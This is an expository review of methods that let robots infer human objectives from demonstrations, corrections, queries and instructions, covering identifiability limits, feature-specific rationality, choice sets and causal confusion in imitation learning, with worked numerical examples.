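Straub and colleagues also measured how well the method recovers two costs and two kinds of noise in four tasks. They used 100 parameter settings for each task and 50 simulated movements for each setting.

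| Task | Median relative error | Maximum entropy method |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Walking to a target | 0.31 | 1.99 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.41 | 3.82 |

An error of 0.11 means that a typical estimate was 11 per cent off. No people took part in the reaching and walking tasks, which Straub and colleagues call "human behavioral tasks". The data again came from the model that the method assumes. The comparison shows that a learner can go badly wrong by treating all of a person's variability as random choice, but it doesn't show how accurate the new method is on people, whose senses and beliefs may not fit the model. Straub and colleagues doubt that the method would scale to many unknown parameters, partly because several solutions may then fit equally well.

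### Different costs, same movements

Some cost functions cannot be told apart even with perfect recordings and the correct model. For example, doubling all the weights, including the one on effort, produces a cost function indistinguishable from the original.

*Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics* (Yu, Ni and Jiang, 2026) describes a less obvious case involving the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a controller for linear dynamics and quadratic costs like the one in the two-hand task. The paper shows that if a body has fewer commands than state variables, one can add a term to the running cost and subtract a matching term from the final cost without changing the best control law.

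A hand on a rail is a simple example. Its state is its distance p from a target and its velocity v, and the command sets its acceleration. Suppose one person pays a penalty of p² at the end of the movement. Another pays 2pv per second throughout, which is a charge for moving away from the target and a refund for moving towards it. Since 2pv is the rate at which p² changes, the second person's payments add up to

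p(end)² − p(start)².

One person cares where the hand ends up, and another cares at every moment whether it is getting closer to its target. Both have the same reasons to act and move in the same way, because neither can change the starting position once the movement has begun.

The difference is harmless in this example because the sum is the same for any hand that moves along the rail, but it can matter in other cases. For example, a running cost of force times velocity, divided by the mass of the person's arm, adds up to a fixed multiple of the person's final v². The same running cost penalizes final velocity differently for a robot arm with a different mass. Two cost functions that are equivalent for the person can therefore imply different movements for the robot.

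Yu and colleagues also prove that only one cost function fits the recordings under certain conditions. They fix the scale and assume that the final weights are a known multiple of the running weights, which rules out the trade between running and final costs. The recordings must start from varied enough states and include the commands. The person's gain must also change over time in every direction of command, as it does towards the end of a movement. If it stays constant, the recordings don't determine how the body responds. In the two-hand task, for instance, a hand that stays where it is until commanded would fit the data just as well as one that drifts 10 per cent of the way back by itself at each step and responds 16 per cent less to commands. The assumed link between final and running weights is also a claim about the person, and their movements may not be enough to confirm it.

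### Good fits with the wrong weights

Real recordings make matters worse, because cost functions that differ in theory may produce movements too similar to tell apart. Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024) examine this problem in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, using a simulated arm that reaches forward in 1.2 seconds. The standard procedure is slow because it computes a full optimal movement for every set of weights it tries. Many researchers have instead used a shortcut that treats the recording itself as optimal and finds the weights that come closest to satisfying the mathematical conditions for an optimum. This means treating every small wobble as part of the person's plan. Bečanović and colleagues report that in earlier tests, noise of a tenth of a degree in the joint angles was enough to produce large errors in the weights. They also complain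 that researchers who use the shortcut rarely check whether the inferred weights reproduce the movement.

Bečanović and colleagues' own method searches for the weights and an optimal movement at the same time, and compares that movement with the recording. It took 0.55 seconds on average, compared with 8.24 for the standard procedure, and handled noise of up to 10 degrees. But for some levels of noise, it recovered the weights badly even though it recovered the movement well. They attribute this to cost terms with similar effects, such as penalties on the joints' velocity and on their jerk. Each test used a single recorded reach, and they expect more recordings to help. A close match between simulated and recorded movements, like the one for the monkey's reaches, is therefore necessary but not sufficient for trusting the weights.

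Researchers usually assume that the weights stay the same throughout a movement. Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let them change. They reanalysed recordings of 15 people who pointed at a vertical bar from five starting postures, 20 times from each. The cost function had seven terms, including joint velocity, joint acceleration, torque and energy, and their method compares movements by the exponential of minus their cost, as in the maximum entropy model. The accuracy of the predicted joint angles, averaged over the five postures, was:

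| Cost function | Average error (degrees) |
|---|---|
| Earlier analysis, constant weights | 15.7 |
| Changing weights, separate for each person and posture | 9.7 |
| Changing weights, separate for each person | 12.5 |
| Changing weights, the same for everyone | 12.5 |

Weights shared by everyone predicted the movements as well as weights fitted to each person, which suggests that the 15 people had similar preferences. The shared cost function improved on constant weights by about 20 per cent. Mehrdad and colleagues report 27 per cent, but they base it on an overall error of 11.2 degrees, which does not match the errors they list for the five postures.

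The penalty on joint acceleration dominated, especially near the start and end of the reach. Mehrdad and colleagues take this as evidence that people's priorities shift as they move. They may be right, but their model had a separate set of seven weights for every two samples of the recording, which should improve the fit whether or not priorities shift. The model also leaves out noise and feedback, and the changing weights may be compensating for that. The optimal controller in the two-hand task corrects less at the very end even though its weights never change.

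The earlier analysis of the same recordings had concluded that energy mattered most. Mehrdad and colleagues argue that its errors were too large to support any conclusion about the cost function. Their own shared cost function is still off by 12.5 degrees on average, so the same doubt applies to it, though less strongly. Two careful analyses of the same 1,500 movements gave different answers about what people were minimising, even though the task involved only two joints and one obvious goal. Which answer is right matters less for a robot than for a theory of the brain, since energy and acceleration both concern the person's body. The robot needs to infer that the finger had to reach the bar and could touch it at any height, which both analyses took as given.

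### Goals and mistakes

All these methods assume that people pursue their goals about as well as noise and imperfect senses allow. In a post on what happens when the learner's model of a person is wrong, Steinhardt and Evans give everyday examples in which this assumption fails. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew the opening hours will infer that they wanted a walk.

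In another example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. Steinhardt and Evans ran an inference program that allowed for random mistakes but not for procrastination. After Alice had waited six days, the program assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally did it, the estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because the program now treated all her behaviour as random mistakes. A second program, which allowed for the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to the immediate future, never assigned a high probability to her not caring. Adding the right bias to the model solved the problem, but this requires the modeller to think of that bias in advance.

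More data do not necessarily help. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a perfect cure for addiction existed. The theory that Bob values smoking and the theory that he is addicted and does not value it both predict his behaviour across many situations. Training a learner only to predict his next action therefore gives it no basis for choosing between them.

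Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, generalise this. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which is everything that leads from the reward to behaviour, including biases and mistakes. The learner knows the behaviour perfectly and has to find p and R. Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. They prove it in one line by choosing a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward is.

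Someone who carries a full cup without spilling may want to keep it level and be good at it. Or they may want to spill the coffee but be so bad at planning that they always do the opposite of what would spill it. They may also want nothing and simply make these movements, or want to make exactly these movements for their own sake. All four explanations predict the same movements, but they differ in what a helpful robot should do. A robot that adopts the goal of spilling the coffee and plans competently will spill it.

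Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the strange ones. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding two minus signs to any program for a sensible planner and reward turns it into a program for the reversed pair, −p and −R. The explanations without a real goal are also short, because a program that generates the person's behaviour needs only a few more lines to present that behaviour as a planner that ignores rewards, or as a reward for behaving in exactly that way.

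They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than these, so a learner that prefers simple explanations would reject it. This is less convincing. They point out that human biases are intricate and that people disagree about what counts as rational, but the same biases also shape the behaviour, so any program that reproduces it has to be long as well. If a person's goals and planning habits are the most compact way to generate their behaviour, explanations that merely repeat the behaviour will be slightly longer. The same reasoning would also imply that a preference for simple theories should mislead physicists, since they could write the whole history of the world into its initial conditions and leave the laws of nature empty. Yet that preference has served them well.

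The reversed pair is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on the conjecture. Its two minus signs make the program longer, but only slightly, and by an amount that depends on the programming language. The particular explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann list would be easy to rule out, but there are many similar ones, and a learner that rules those out too relies on detailed assumptions about what people are like.

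Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are plausible and what counts as roughly rational, and that it cannot get these from observation alone. People evidently share some of them, since they often agree about what others want. For cups and laptops, fairly mild assumptions may be enough. An experimenter can tell people what to aim for, measure how well they do it, and assume that they are about as competent when nobody has told them the goal. This assumption is much safer for a practised movement of a few seconds than for Alice's nine days or Bob's smoking. Assuming a single level of competence may still be too coarse, because someone can control the tilt of a cup expertly and hardly notice the laptop.

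## Telling indifference from inattention

The distance from the laptop varied widely across the five carries. The person may have been indifferent to the laptop or inattentive, or may have tried to stay clear of it and failed because keeping the cup level was already hard. A robot can safely ignore the laptop only if the person was indifferent to it.

Merker and colleagues designed Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying for this situation. The robot looks for features that nobody seems to have controlled, requests new demonstrations that focus on them, and learns the weights from the old and new demonstrations together.

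### A rationality coefficient for each feature

The usual maximum entropy model has one rationality coefficient, so it treats people as equally reliable about every part of their objective. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own. Written with costs instead of rewards, their model is

P(movement) ∝ exp(−(β₁w₁φ₁ + β₂w₂φ₂ + …)),

where φ₁ is the amount of the first feature in the movement, w₁ is its weight, and β₁ is how reliably the person's behaviour reflects that weight. The coefficient is low if the person isn't attending to the feature, finds it physically hard to control, or has no occasion to show how to handle it.

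As with a single coefficient, the demonstrations can reveal only the product of each coefficient and its weight. Suppose Anna and Ben both give tilt a weight of 1 and attend to it with a coefficient of 1. Anna gives the laptop a weight of 0.01 and also attends to it with a coefficient of 1. Ben gives it a weight of 0.5 but attends to it with a coefficient of only 0.02. The product is 0.01 for both, so both prefer the route of carry 1 to that of carry 4 with probability 0.65, and recording more carries under the same conditions would not tell them apart.

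Yet Anna and Ben need different robots. Anna's weights give carry 1 a slightly lower penalty, so a robot that makes no mistakes should take the route close to the laptop. Ben's weights give carry 1 a penalty of 21 and carry 4 a penalty of 4, so the robot should take the wide route. If Ben's coefficient were exactly zero, any weight would fit his behaviour, including one for a person who likes cups near laptops.

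Changing the coefficient while the weight stays the same distinguishes indifference from inattention. If Anna and Ben both now watch the laptop and their coefficients for it are 1, Ben's product rises to 0.5 and he takes the wide route almost every time, while Anna behaves as before. This is why Merker and colleagues describe the robot's question as a causal intervention.

### Finding the features that nobody controlled

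Before the robot can ask, it needs a baseline for deciding which variances are high. To get one, Merker and colleagues simulate a demonstrator for every possible subset of the features, which makes 16 demonstrators for four features. Each one controls the features in its subset and ignores the rest. A program collects 20 demonstrations from each, repeatedly draws 10 at random, and computes the variances. This gives every feature two reference distributions of variance, one from demonstrators that controlled it and one from those that did not.

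The next table applies this to the five carries, using invented reference values. It assumes sample variances follow a scaled chi-squared distribution, the shape Merker and colleagues fit to theirs.

| Feature | Observed variance | Typical variance if controlled | Typical variance if ignored | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup tilt | 0.3 | 0.5 | 30 | Controlled, by a factor of about 1,100 |
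| Distance from laptop | 194.5 | 40 | 250 | Ignored, by a factor of about 90 |
| Distance from wall | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Neither |

The wall no longer misleads the learner, because its two reference distributions are the same. The units no longer matter either, because the learner compares each variance only with other variances of the same feature.

The program then scores every possible set of underspecified features. It multiplies the likelihoods of the observed variances, using the "ignored" distribution for features in the set and the "controlled" one for the others, then multiplies the result by the set's prior probability. It picks the set with the highest score. Here that set would include the laptop and exclude tilt, and whether it included the wall would depend on the prior. Multiplying the likelihoods treats the features as independent, which Merker and colleagues admit is often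 false. In the five carries, tilt and laptop distance had a correlation of 0.88.

So far, the procedure has found features that the person didn't control, but not why they didn't control them. A cluttered table has many such features, and asking about all of them would waste the person's time. Merker and colleagues therefore use a language model, GPT-5.2, to screen the features before the robot looks at any variances. The model takes a description of the task and labels a feature relevant only if a typical person would expect ignoring it to cause trouble. It must label uncertain cases irrelevant.

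This keeps the robot from asking about the apple next to the laptop, but it relies on a guess about typical people, not on evidence about this person. If someone has an unusual reason to keep coffee away from the apple, the robot will never ask about it. Asking an unnecessary question is less harmful, since a person whose laptop is broken only has to answer a question they find pointless.

### Asking for new demonstrations

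For each feature it has flagged, the robot fills in a template, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for demonstrations that focus on that feature. In the new demonstrations, the learner assigns a high coefficient to the named feature and a low one to everything else. It does the reverse for the original demonstrations. It then searches for a single set of weights that fits both groups, so it learns about tilt mostly from the original demonstrations and about the laptop mostly from the new ones.

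The product problem is only partly solved, because the learner still observes only β times w and now divides by an assumed value of β. If it assumes 1 for the laptop and the person's real coefficient is 0.5, it will learn half the correct weight. Merker and colleagues choose the high and low values by testing them on simulated feedback.

The researchers first tried the method on a simulated robot arm carrying coffee over a table. The relevant features were the distance from a laptop, the distance from a person, the height above the table and how upright the cup was. Simulated demonstrators gave 10 demonstrations in which they completely ignored one or two of these features, then up to five more in which they attended only to those the robot had named. The researchers scored the learned reward function by averaging the true rewards of the 20 test motions it ranked highest.

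The method generally recovered the true objective faster than asking about features chosen at random, and came close to a version that was always given the correct list of features the demonstrator had ignored. It kept this advantage when the scene also contained an irrelevant apple, bowl, fork and marker. Height above the table was an exception. A missing weight does no harm if the other weights lead to the same behaviour, and demonstrators who attended to the other three features also happened to keep the cup low, so the robot did well on height from the start.

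These conditions favour detection because the simulated demonstrators, like those used to produce the reference distributions, either controlled a feature or ignored it entirely. Real people can pay partial attention to a feature, and their attention can drift during a single carry.

### What twelve people did with the question

In the study with people, 12 participants guided a real robot arm by hand. They taught it about two neglected features, distance from a person and distance from the laptop, giving three demonstrations for each. Before the demonstrations, the robot either offered no guidance, performed the task as it had learned it so far, or named the feature it was uncertain about. Each participant went through all three conditions.

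The researchers combined these demonstrations with a fixed initial set and measured how much the score of the learned reward changed. A score difference of 1 would be the whole range of rewards among the test motions. Merker and colleagues report these average changes:

| Before the new demonstrations | Change in score |
|---|---|
| The robot named the feature | +0.021 |
| The robot gave no guidance | −0.018 |
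| The robot showed what it had learned | −0.016 |

Naming the feature gives a small but statistically clear advantage, which depends on the weighting. Only the demonstrations in the first row had the special coefficients. When the researchers weighted those demonstrations like any others, the change was −0.017, no better than without guidance. When they applied the special coefficients in all three conditions, naming the feature still did slightly better, but the differences were no longer significant.

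The main benefit of the question may be that it establishes what the answer is about. This matters because a robot that hasn't named a feature has no grounds for assuming that the person attended to it. Participants who had only watched the robot often misjudged which feature it was getting wrong.

When the robot asked about one feature of the task, people became less careful about the others. When it asked about the distance from the person, the standard deviation of participants' average distances from the laptop was 3.4 times as large as without guidance. A learner that took all demonstrations at face value could mistake this wider variation for indifference to the laptop.

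Second, the robot's question drew attention to the right feature, but people disagreed about what it meant. Some took "uncertain about distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance, and moved closer than they had before. Others stayed as far away as they could. For the distance from the person, the standard deviation between participants rose from 0.022 without guidance to 0.099 with it, while the average hardly changed.

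The robot always named the feature that really was underspecified, so the study did not test detection of underspecified features. All participants heard in advance that the cup should stay upright, low, and away from both people and electronics, so nobody was indifferent to these features. The study therefore tested a remedy for inattention, not a way of distinguishing it from indifference. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could first ask whether a feature matters at all, which would be a more direct test for indifference.

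### Choosing between two motions

A person who struggled to show the robot something the first time may struggle again. In a follow-up study, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot shows two motions and asks which one the person prefers.

A robot that asks a person to compare pairs of motions usually starts from what it learned from the demonstrations. If the person wasn't paying attention to the laptop but the robot assumed they were, it may start out confident that the laptop hardly matters, and the first few answers only correct this mistake. Merker and colleagues instead keep the starting estimates for features the person controlled, erase those for underspecified features, and hold the weights of irrelevant features close to zero. At each step, the robot picks the pair whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty most. These pairs tend to differ in the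 erased features, because the robot is uncertain about those.

In simulation, this approach scored on average 13 per cent higher than the usual one after five questions and 11 per cent higher after ten. But it also made detection mistakes more harmful. If the robot wrongly flags a feature that the person had controlled well, it replaces a good estimate with a worse one and then has to use questions to relearn what it already knew.

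The researchers also tested telling people which feature to look at while they chose. Suppose the robot shows carry 1 and carry 4, which has more clearance but also more tilt. A person who considers every feature and chooses carry 4 probably gives the laptop more than a thirty-sixth of the weight of tilt, by the same cost comparison as before. A person who looks only at the laptop will choose carry 4 if they want any clearance. From that choice, the robot can infer that the laptop matters to them, but not how much tilt they would accept for the extra clearance.

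The simulations support this. When one feature was underspecified, answers that considered only that feature improved the score at first, but the score fell as more of them came in. In the accompanying study of 12 people, one participant had the same difficulty and was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. Even so, both the edited starting point and the explanation significantly improved the learned rewards after ten questions, and the two together worked better than either alone. The researchers again supplied the correct list of underspecified features and told participants what to care about.

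Participants also found choosing much less physically demanding, rating it 3.8 on average, compared with 31.7 for guiding the arm by hand in the earlier study. Overall workload did not differ significantly, and the ratings come from two separate groups of 12.

### What the person was able to show

Asking questions won't help a person who is paying careful attention and knows what they want but can't steer the robot well enough to show it. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, studied people who taught a robot arm with a joystick. They use the term "choice set" for the motions a person is able to demonstrate. Most earlier learning algorithms treated every motion the robot could perform as part of this set.

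An invented case shows what can go wrong. The arm can carry a cup at a tilt of 0, 20, 40 or 60 degrees, but a beginner can manage only 40 or 60. They want the cup level, so they show 40. The learner considers two explanations, that every 10 degrees of tilt costs the person 1 unit, or that every 10 degrees is worth 1 unit to them because they want to spill. By the maximum entropy formula, the probability of choosing 40 degrees is as follows:

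| Motions the learner compares | If the person wants the cup level | If the person wants to spill |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 40 and 60 degrees | 0.016 | 0.117 |
| 40 and 60 degrees | 0.881 | 0.119 |

The learner favours spilling by 7.4 to 1 when the comparison includes all four motions, but favours a level cup by the same odds when it includes only the two that the person could produce.

The learner doesn't know the person's choice set, so it will either overestimate or underestimate what the person can do. Jonnavittula and Losey proved that if the person always picks their best available motion, a learner that overestimates may become certain of the wrong objective, while one that underestimates will, at worst, learn nothing. They therefore recommend erring toward underestimation.

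Waiting for people to reveal their limits would take too long, because they seldom show their worst when teaching. Someone with a rationality coefficient of 5 who can either tilt a cup or flip it over has at most a 29 per cent chance of flipping it even once in 50 demonstrations. The method instead generates alternatives from the demonstration itself. It adds noise to the path, and works out what would have happened if the person had given fewer joystick commands or changed them less often. The robot then searches for an objective under which the real demonstration is better than these sloppier versions.

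Ten students tested the method on three tasks. In one, moving the arm across the table also tipped the cup, so nobody could demonstrate carrying it level. The method recovered the true weights more accurately than both a standard learner and a learner that compared the demonstration only with noisy copies of it.

This idea relies on the demonstration being close to the best the person could do. If a skilled person tilts the cup on purpose, and sloppier motions would have tilted it further, the robot will straighten the cup against their wishes. But the idea also exposes a gap in the reference distributions that Merker and colleagues use, because their simulated demonstrators can all control any feature they attend to. A joystick beginner trying to keep a cup level may vary its tilt as much as a simulated demonstrator who ignores tilt, and asking the beginner to focus on tilt will not improve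 their control.

### Corrections, and features the robot lacks

People can also correct a robot by pushing its arm while it is working. A push shows what is wrong with the robot's current motion, so it tends to concern the features that the demonstrations failed to convey. But pushes are imprecise. A person who moves the cup 15 cm further from the laptop may tip it 4 degrees in the process. If the learner adjusts every weight according to how much the push changed each feature, it will infer that the person wants both more clearance and more tilt.

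In 2018 Andrea Bajcsy and others proposed learning from corrections one feature at a time, and *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) sets out the rule. The learner assumes that the person means to change only one feature at any given moment, infers which one, and updates only that weight. The person can correct a different feature a moment later. In the example, this keeps the weight on tilt from changing. But if a push was meant to bring the cup both lower and further away, the learner would miss one of the two changes.

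Single pushes can also mislead because people plan ahead. A person may make a push that does little good by itself but prepares for the next one. Li and Canberk (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, pointed out that earlier methods treated each correction as independent. In remote and in-person experiments, people conveyed their objective best when the robot interpreted the sequence of pushes as a whole.

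Nothing so far helps if the feature the person cares about isn't on the robot's list. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who pushes the robot's arm down to keep cups near the table, when the robot has no feature for height. An ordinary learner would adjust the weights on the features it does have to fit the push as well as possible, and so learn something the person never meant.

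Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate one overall rationality coefficient together with the weights. If no set of weights explains the push well, the coefficient is low, and the robot can treat the push as unexplained. A low value suggests that the robot's list is missing a feature, not that the person was careless. Coefficients for separate features cannot reveal this omission, since a missing feature has no coefficient. The overall coefficient can also fail to reveal it, because the more features the robot has, the more easily some combination of them will roughly fit a push that was about something else. The robot will then attribute the remaining mismatch to noise.

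Once a robot detects that it is missing a feature, it can ask the person to teach it. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) introduced feature traces for this. The person places the arm where the missing feature is strong and moves it to where the feature is weak, for example from directly above a laptop to well away from it. Because the feature only decreases along the way, every earlier point in a trace should score higher than every later one, so a trace with 10 points gives 45 ordered pairs for learning the feature. The robot asks just after a correction, when the person presumably knows what they were trying to correct.

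*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends this to demonstrations. The person teaches each feature separately, then shows how they combine. Learning the features first took less data and generalised better than learning the whole reward at once. However, the person must be able to isolate a feature by moving an arm, which is easy for distance from a laptop but harder for something like handling a fragile object with care.

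### Saying what matters

It is often easier to say "stay away from the laptop" than to demonstrate it. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, pair each demonstration with an instruction of this sort. They describe the scene by 19 numbers, which give the position and orientation of the robot's hand and the positions of the things around it. GPT-4o reads the instruction and marks the numbers that matter for it. During training, a program adds random noise to each unmarked number in turn and penalises any change in the learned reward:

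loss = misfit to the demonstrations + λ × change in reward when unmarked numbers change.

The constant λ sets how strongly the penalty enforces the marks. Strong evidence from the demonstrations can still override a wrong mark, whereas deleting the unmarked numbers would be easier but would make the language model's mistakes final. In simulation, deletion did poorly with the language model's marks, while the penalty still worked. An earlier method that used instructions without marks needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations for comparable results.

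Instructions can be as ambiguous as movements. If the person says only "stay away", GPT-5 receives the instruction, the demonstration, and the shortest path between the same two points, and has to explain why the two paths differ. If the hand swings wide around the laptop, the person probably meant "stay away from the laptop". The shortest path is another baseline, showing how someone with no preferences about the scene would move. Across six preferences, this method recovered the intended instruction in 76 per cent of cases.

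Clarifying the instruction raised the share of marked numbers that mattered from 53 to about 70 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for instructions that were clear from the start. However, the share of important numbers that the model marked fell slightly, from 91 to 88 per cent, and for a robot carrying coffee, missing an important number is a worse mistake than marking an irrelevant one.

Hwang and colleagues also tested the method on a real robot arm, with 1,200 demonstrations by two experts. The gap between the motions it chose and the best available ones was 45 per cent smaller than with the earlier method. Experts following a stated preference suit this test, but they leave out the hard case, where the instruction is vague and the movement is inattentive, so neither can reliably correct the other. Suppose someone says "stay away", meaning from the laptop, but passes close to it because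 they are watching the brim. The demonstration then suggests they meant some other object, and the language model will misinterpret the instruction.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) similarly revises the list of features using verbal corrections and sets the weights using demonstrations. This makes sense because language is better for identifying features, while demonstrations are better for showing how much each one matters. "Stay away from the laptop" identifies the feature but doesn't indicate how many degrees of tilt another 10 cm of clearance is worth.

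### Choosing the next scene and probing the last one

Sometimes the person can't show what they want because of the setting. If every carry starts 60 cm from the wall, the remedy is to start somewhere else. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, automate the choice of starting point for demonstrators who must avoid a region the learner can't see. They assume the demonstrator takes the shortest smooth path that avoids it. Wherever the path touches the region's edge, the learner can infer where the edge is and which way it faces.

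A Gaussian process then estimates the rest of the edge and the uncertainty at each part of it. The program finds the most uncertain point on a plausible edge and chooses a start and a goal so that the shortest path between them should touch the edge at that point. In the laptop example, it might put the start and goal on opposite sides of the keyboard. A person who doesn't mind carrying the cup over the laptop will go straight across, while one who wants 10 cm of clearance will go around at that distance. This makes the method well suited to finding limits, which are hard to detect from variance.

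For a simulated wheeled vehicle and three differently shaped regions, the learner misjudged at most 0.4 per cent of test points, compared with 0.9 to 5.1 per cent when it picked starts and goals at random. But a computer calculated optimal demonstrations for all of these tests. A real person may keep a wider margin than they need, or cut a corner while watching the brim, and either would make the learner misplace the region's edge.

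The robot can also test whether the person had any choice. A peg that slides in a straight line may be in a groove, or it may be on a flat surface where the person chose to move it straight. Li and Brock (2026), in *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, point out that practised people do such tasks with so little contact that the recorded forces don't distinguish the two cases. Their robot replays the demonstration and, halfway through each stretch of contact, pushes gently to one side. If something blocks the push, the peg is in a groove, and its straight path is no evidence of what the person wanted. If the peg moves freely, the person could have strayed from the line, which leaves intent and habit as explanations. The push tests only what is physically possible, so it cannot show whether somebody minds having coffee near their laptop.

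The robot saw one demonstration of fitting a part into a puzzle and then did this probing. It went on to solve the same puzzle and two with different internal shapes in all 10 attempts at each. Four other learning methods had 30 demonstrations and never solved any of the puzzles. A method that replayed the demonstrated path, adapted to the puzzle's new position, solved the original puzzle 9 times out of 10 but never solved the other two. Li and Brock's robot also searches for the hole and adjusts to contact forces as it moves, so it is unclear how much of its success comes from the probing.

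## Separating causes from accompaniments in the scene

To perform a task somewhere other than where it was demonstrated, a robot needs to know which things in the original scene the right action depended on. Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) give the example in *CIVIL* of a person who reaches for a cup that always has a bowl next to it. The robot could learn to go to the cup, or to a spot beside the bowl.

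The table gives invented positions along the edge of a counter. In the three demonstrations, the hand goes to the cup, and the bowl is 20 cm to the right of the cup.

| Scene | Cup (cm) | Bowl (cm) | "Go to the cup" (cm) | "Go 20 cm left of the bowl" (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 30 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Demonstration 2 | 42 | 62 | 42 | 42 |
| Demonstration 3 | 55 | 75 | 55 | 55 |
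| New scene | 40 | 90 | 40 | 70 |

Both rules fit the demonstrations perfectly, and so does every mixture of them:

hand = a × cup + (1 − a) × (bowl − 20), for any number a.

One demonstration in the new scene would narrow down *a*, because the hand goes to 40 cm only if *a* is 1. Even a hundred more demonstrations with the original spacing would not narrow it down.

A feature that never varies causes the same problem. If a kettle always stands at 100 cm, the learner can add b × (kettle − 100), which is always zero, to any rule, for any number b.

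Dai and colleagues state this in matrix form. Let X hold the observations and U the actions, and suppose the learner looks for weights W with XW = U. If XV = 0 for some nonzero weights V, then W + V fits exactly as well as W. This requires an exact linear relation between observations, though Dai and colleagues write as if any correlation were enough. If the bowl shifts a little relative to the cup, the data still determine the weights, but imprecisely. With a correlation of r between the two positions, the variance of each estimated weight is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, which is about 5 times for a correlation of 0.9 and 50 times for 0.99.

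### Two ways to use variation

The simple rule from the five carries treats variation in what the person does as a sign of indifference. The learner can also use variation in the scene. When something the person did not control changes, such as where the laptop stands, the learner checks whether the person's action changes too. If the person takes the same route with the laptop in five different places, the laptop probably doesn't matter to the route.

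Confusing causes with accompaniments leads to mistakes. In the three reaches above, the hand's final position varies widely, but only because the cup's position does.

An unchanged action is also inconclusive, because the person may want only a minimum clearance from the laptop or may not have noticed it.

*SparTa* (Röfer, Heppert and Valada, 2026) depends on both kinds of variation. Its program tracks every object in a demonstration and detects when each one starts and stops moving with a hand. When the person puts an object down, the program compares that object's position relative to every other object across demonstrations. It keeps only the one relative to which the placed object's position is most consistent, and discards the rest as irrelevant.

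Röfer and colleagues tested this on 950 demonstrations of 27 tasks. The models became less accurate when the program had to choose a single reference object, most of all in two tasks with two possible goal locations. These locations had hardly moved relative to each other, so the spread of the demonstrations was almost the same relative to either, and the researchers conclude that the right one could not be identified from the data.

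Suppose a person puts a cup on a coaster with an error of 1 cm (one standard deviation), and the coaster's distance from a nearby tray varies by 0.5 cm. If both are normally distributed, a learner that picks the object whose distance from the cup varies less will wrongly choose the tray about one time in three after five demonstrations, and about one time in seven after twenty. If someone moves the tray between demonstrations so that its distance from the coaster varies by 5 cm, the learner will choose wrongly less than one time in 200 after only five demonstrations.

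### Causal confusion

Behaviour cloning trains a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation. It is especially vulnerable to accompaniments because the policy only has to predict the demonstrator's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) drew attention to policies that rely on something that accompanied the right action but did not cause it.

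"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on images that include the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the driver's recorded actions very well, but on the road the light comes on only after the car brakes, so it can't trigger the braking. A network trained on images without the dashboard drives better, even though it has less information, because it has to rely on the pedestrian in front of the car instead.

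A rule can predict a driver's actions very accurately and still fail when it controls the car. Suppose a driver brakes for 20 consecutive frames in every 200. The rule "do what you did in the previous frame" is right in 198 of those 200 frames, or 99 per cent, but a car that follows it and starts with its brakes off will never brake.

De Haan and colleagues tested the effect in five simulated tasks: driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing three Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, with and without information about the previous action. In the games, a small digit in the corner of the screen showed that action. The networks given this information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or failed completely. In Pong, the network that saw the digit was better at predicting demonstrations it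 had not trained on, but worse at playing. Testing a policy on unseen recordings from the same source therefore does not reveal the problem, because those recordings contain the accompaniment too.

The experimenters added the misleading digit, and programs produced the demonstrations. An experiment by Dequan Wang and others, which de Haan and colleagues cite, is better evidence that this happens when nobody plants a misleading cue. In a realistic driving game, a policy that also received the car's recent path predicted the recordings better than one that didn't, but it covered only about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on this common case, in which a learner that sees the recent past copies the previous action.

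### Experiments to find the causes

If each of n inputs may or may not influence the demonstrator, there are 2ⁿ possible explanations. For the 30 numbers that de Haan and colleagues used to describe a frame of Pong, that is over a billion. They train one network to cover all these explanations by blanking out a random subset of the inputs at each step and giving the network a list of which ones are missing. They then run the network on the task with different subsets. A linear model estimates how much each input adds to the score, and the search moves towards the subsets that score best.

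In the two simplest tasks, this method identified the true causes within tens of attempts. But it needs a score for every attempt, so somebody must already be able to tell good performance from bad. These scores are evidence about intent that the demonstrations did not contain. The researchers also tried asking the expert what to do in situations where the candidate policies disagreed most. This worked in the two simple tasks but not in the Atari games.

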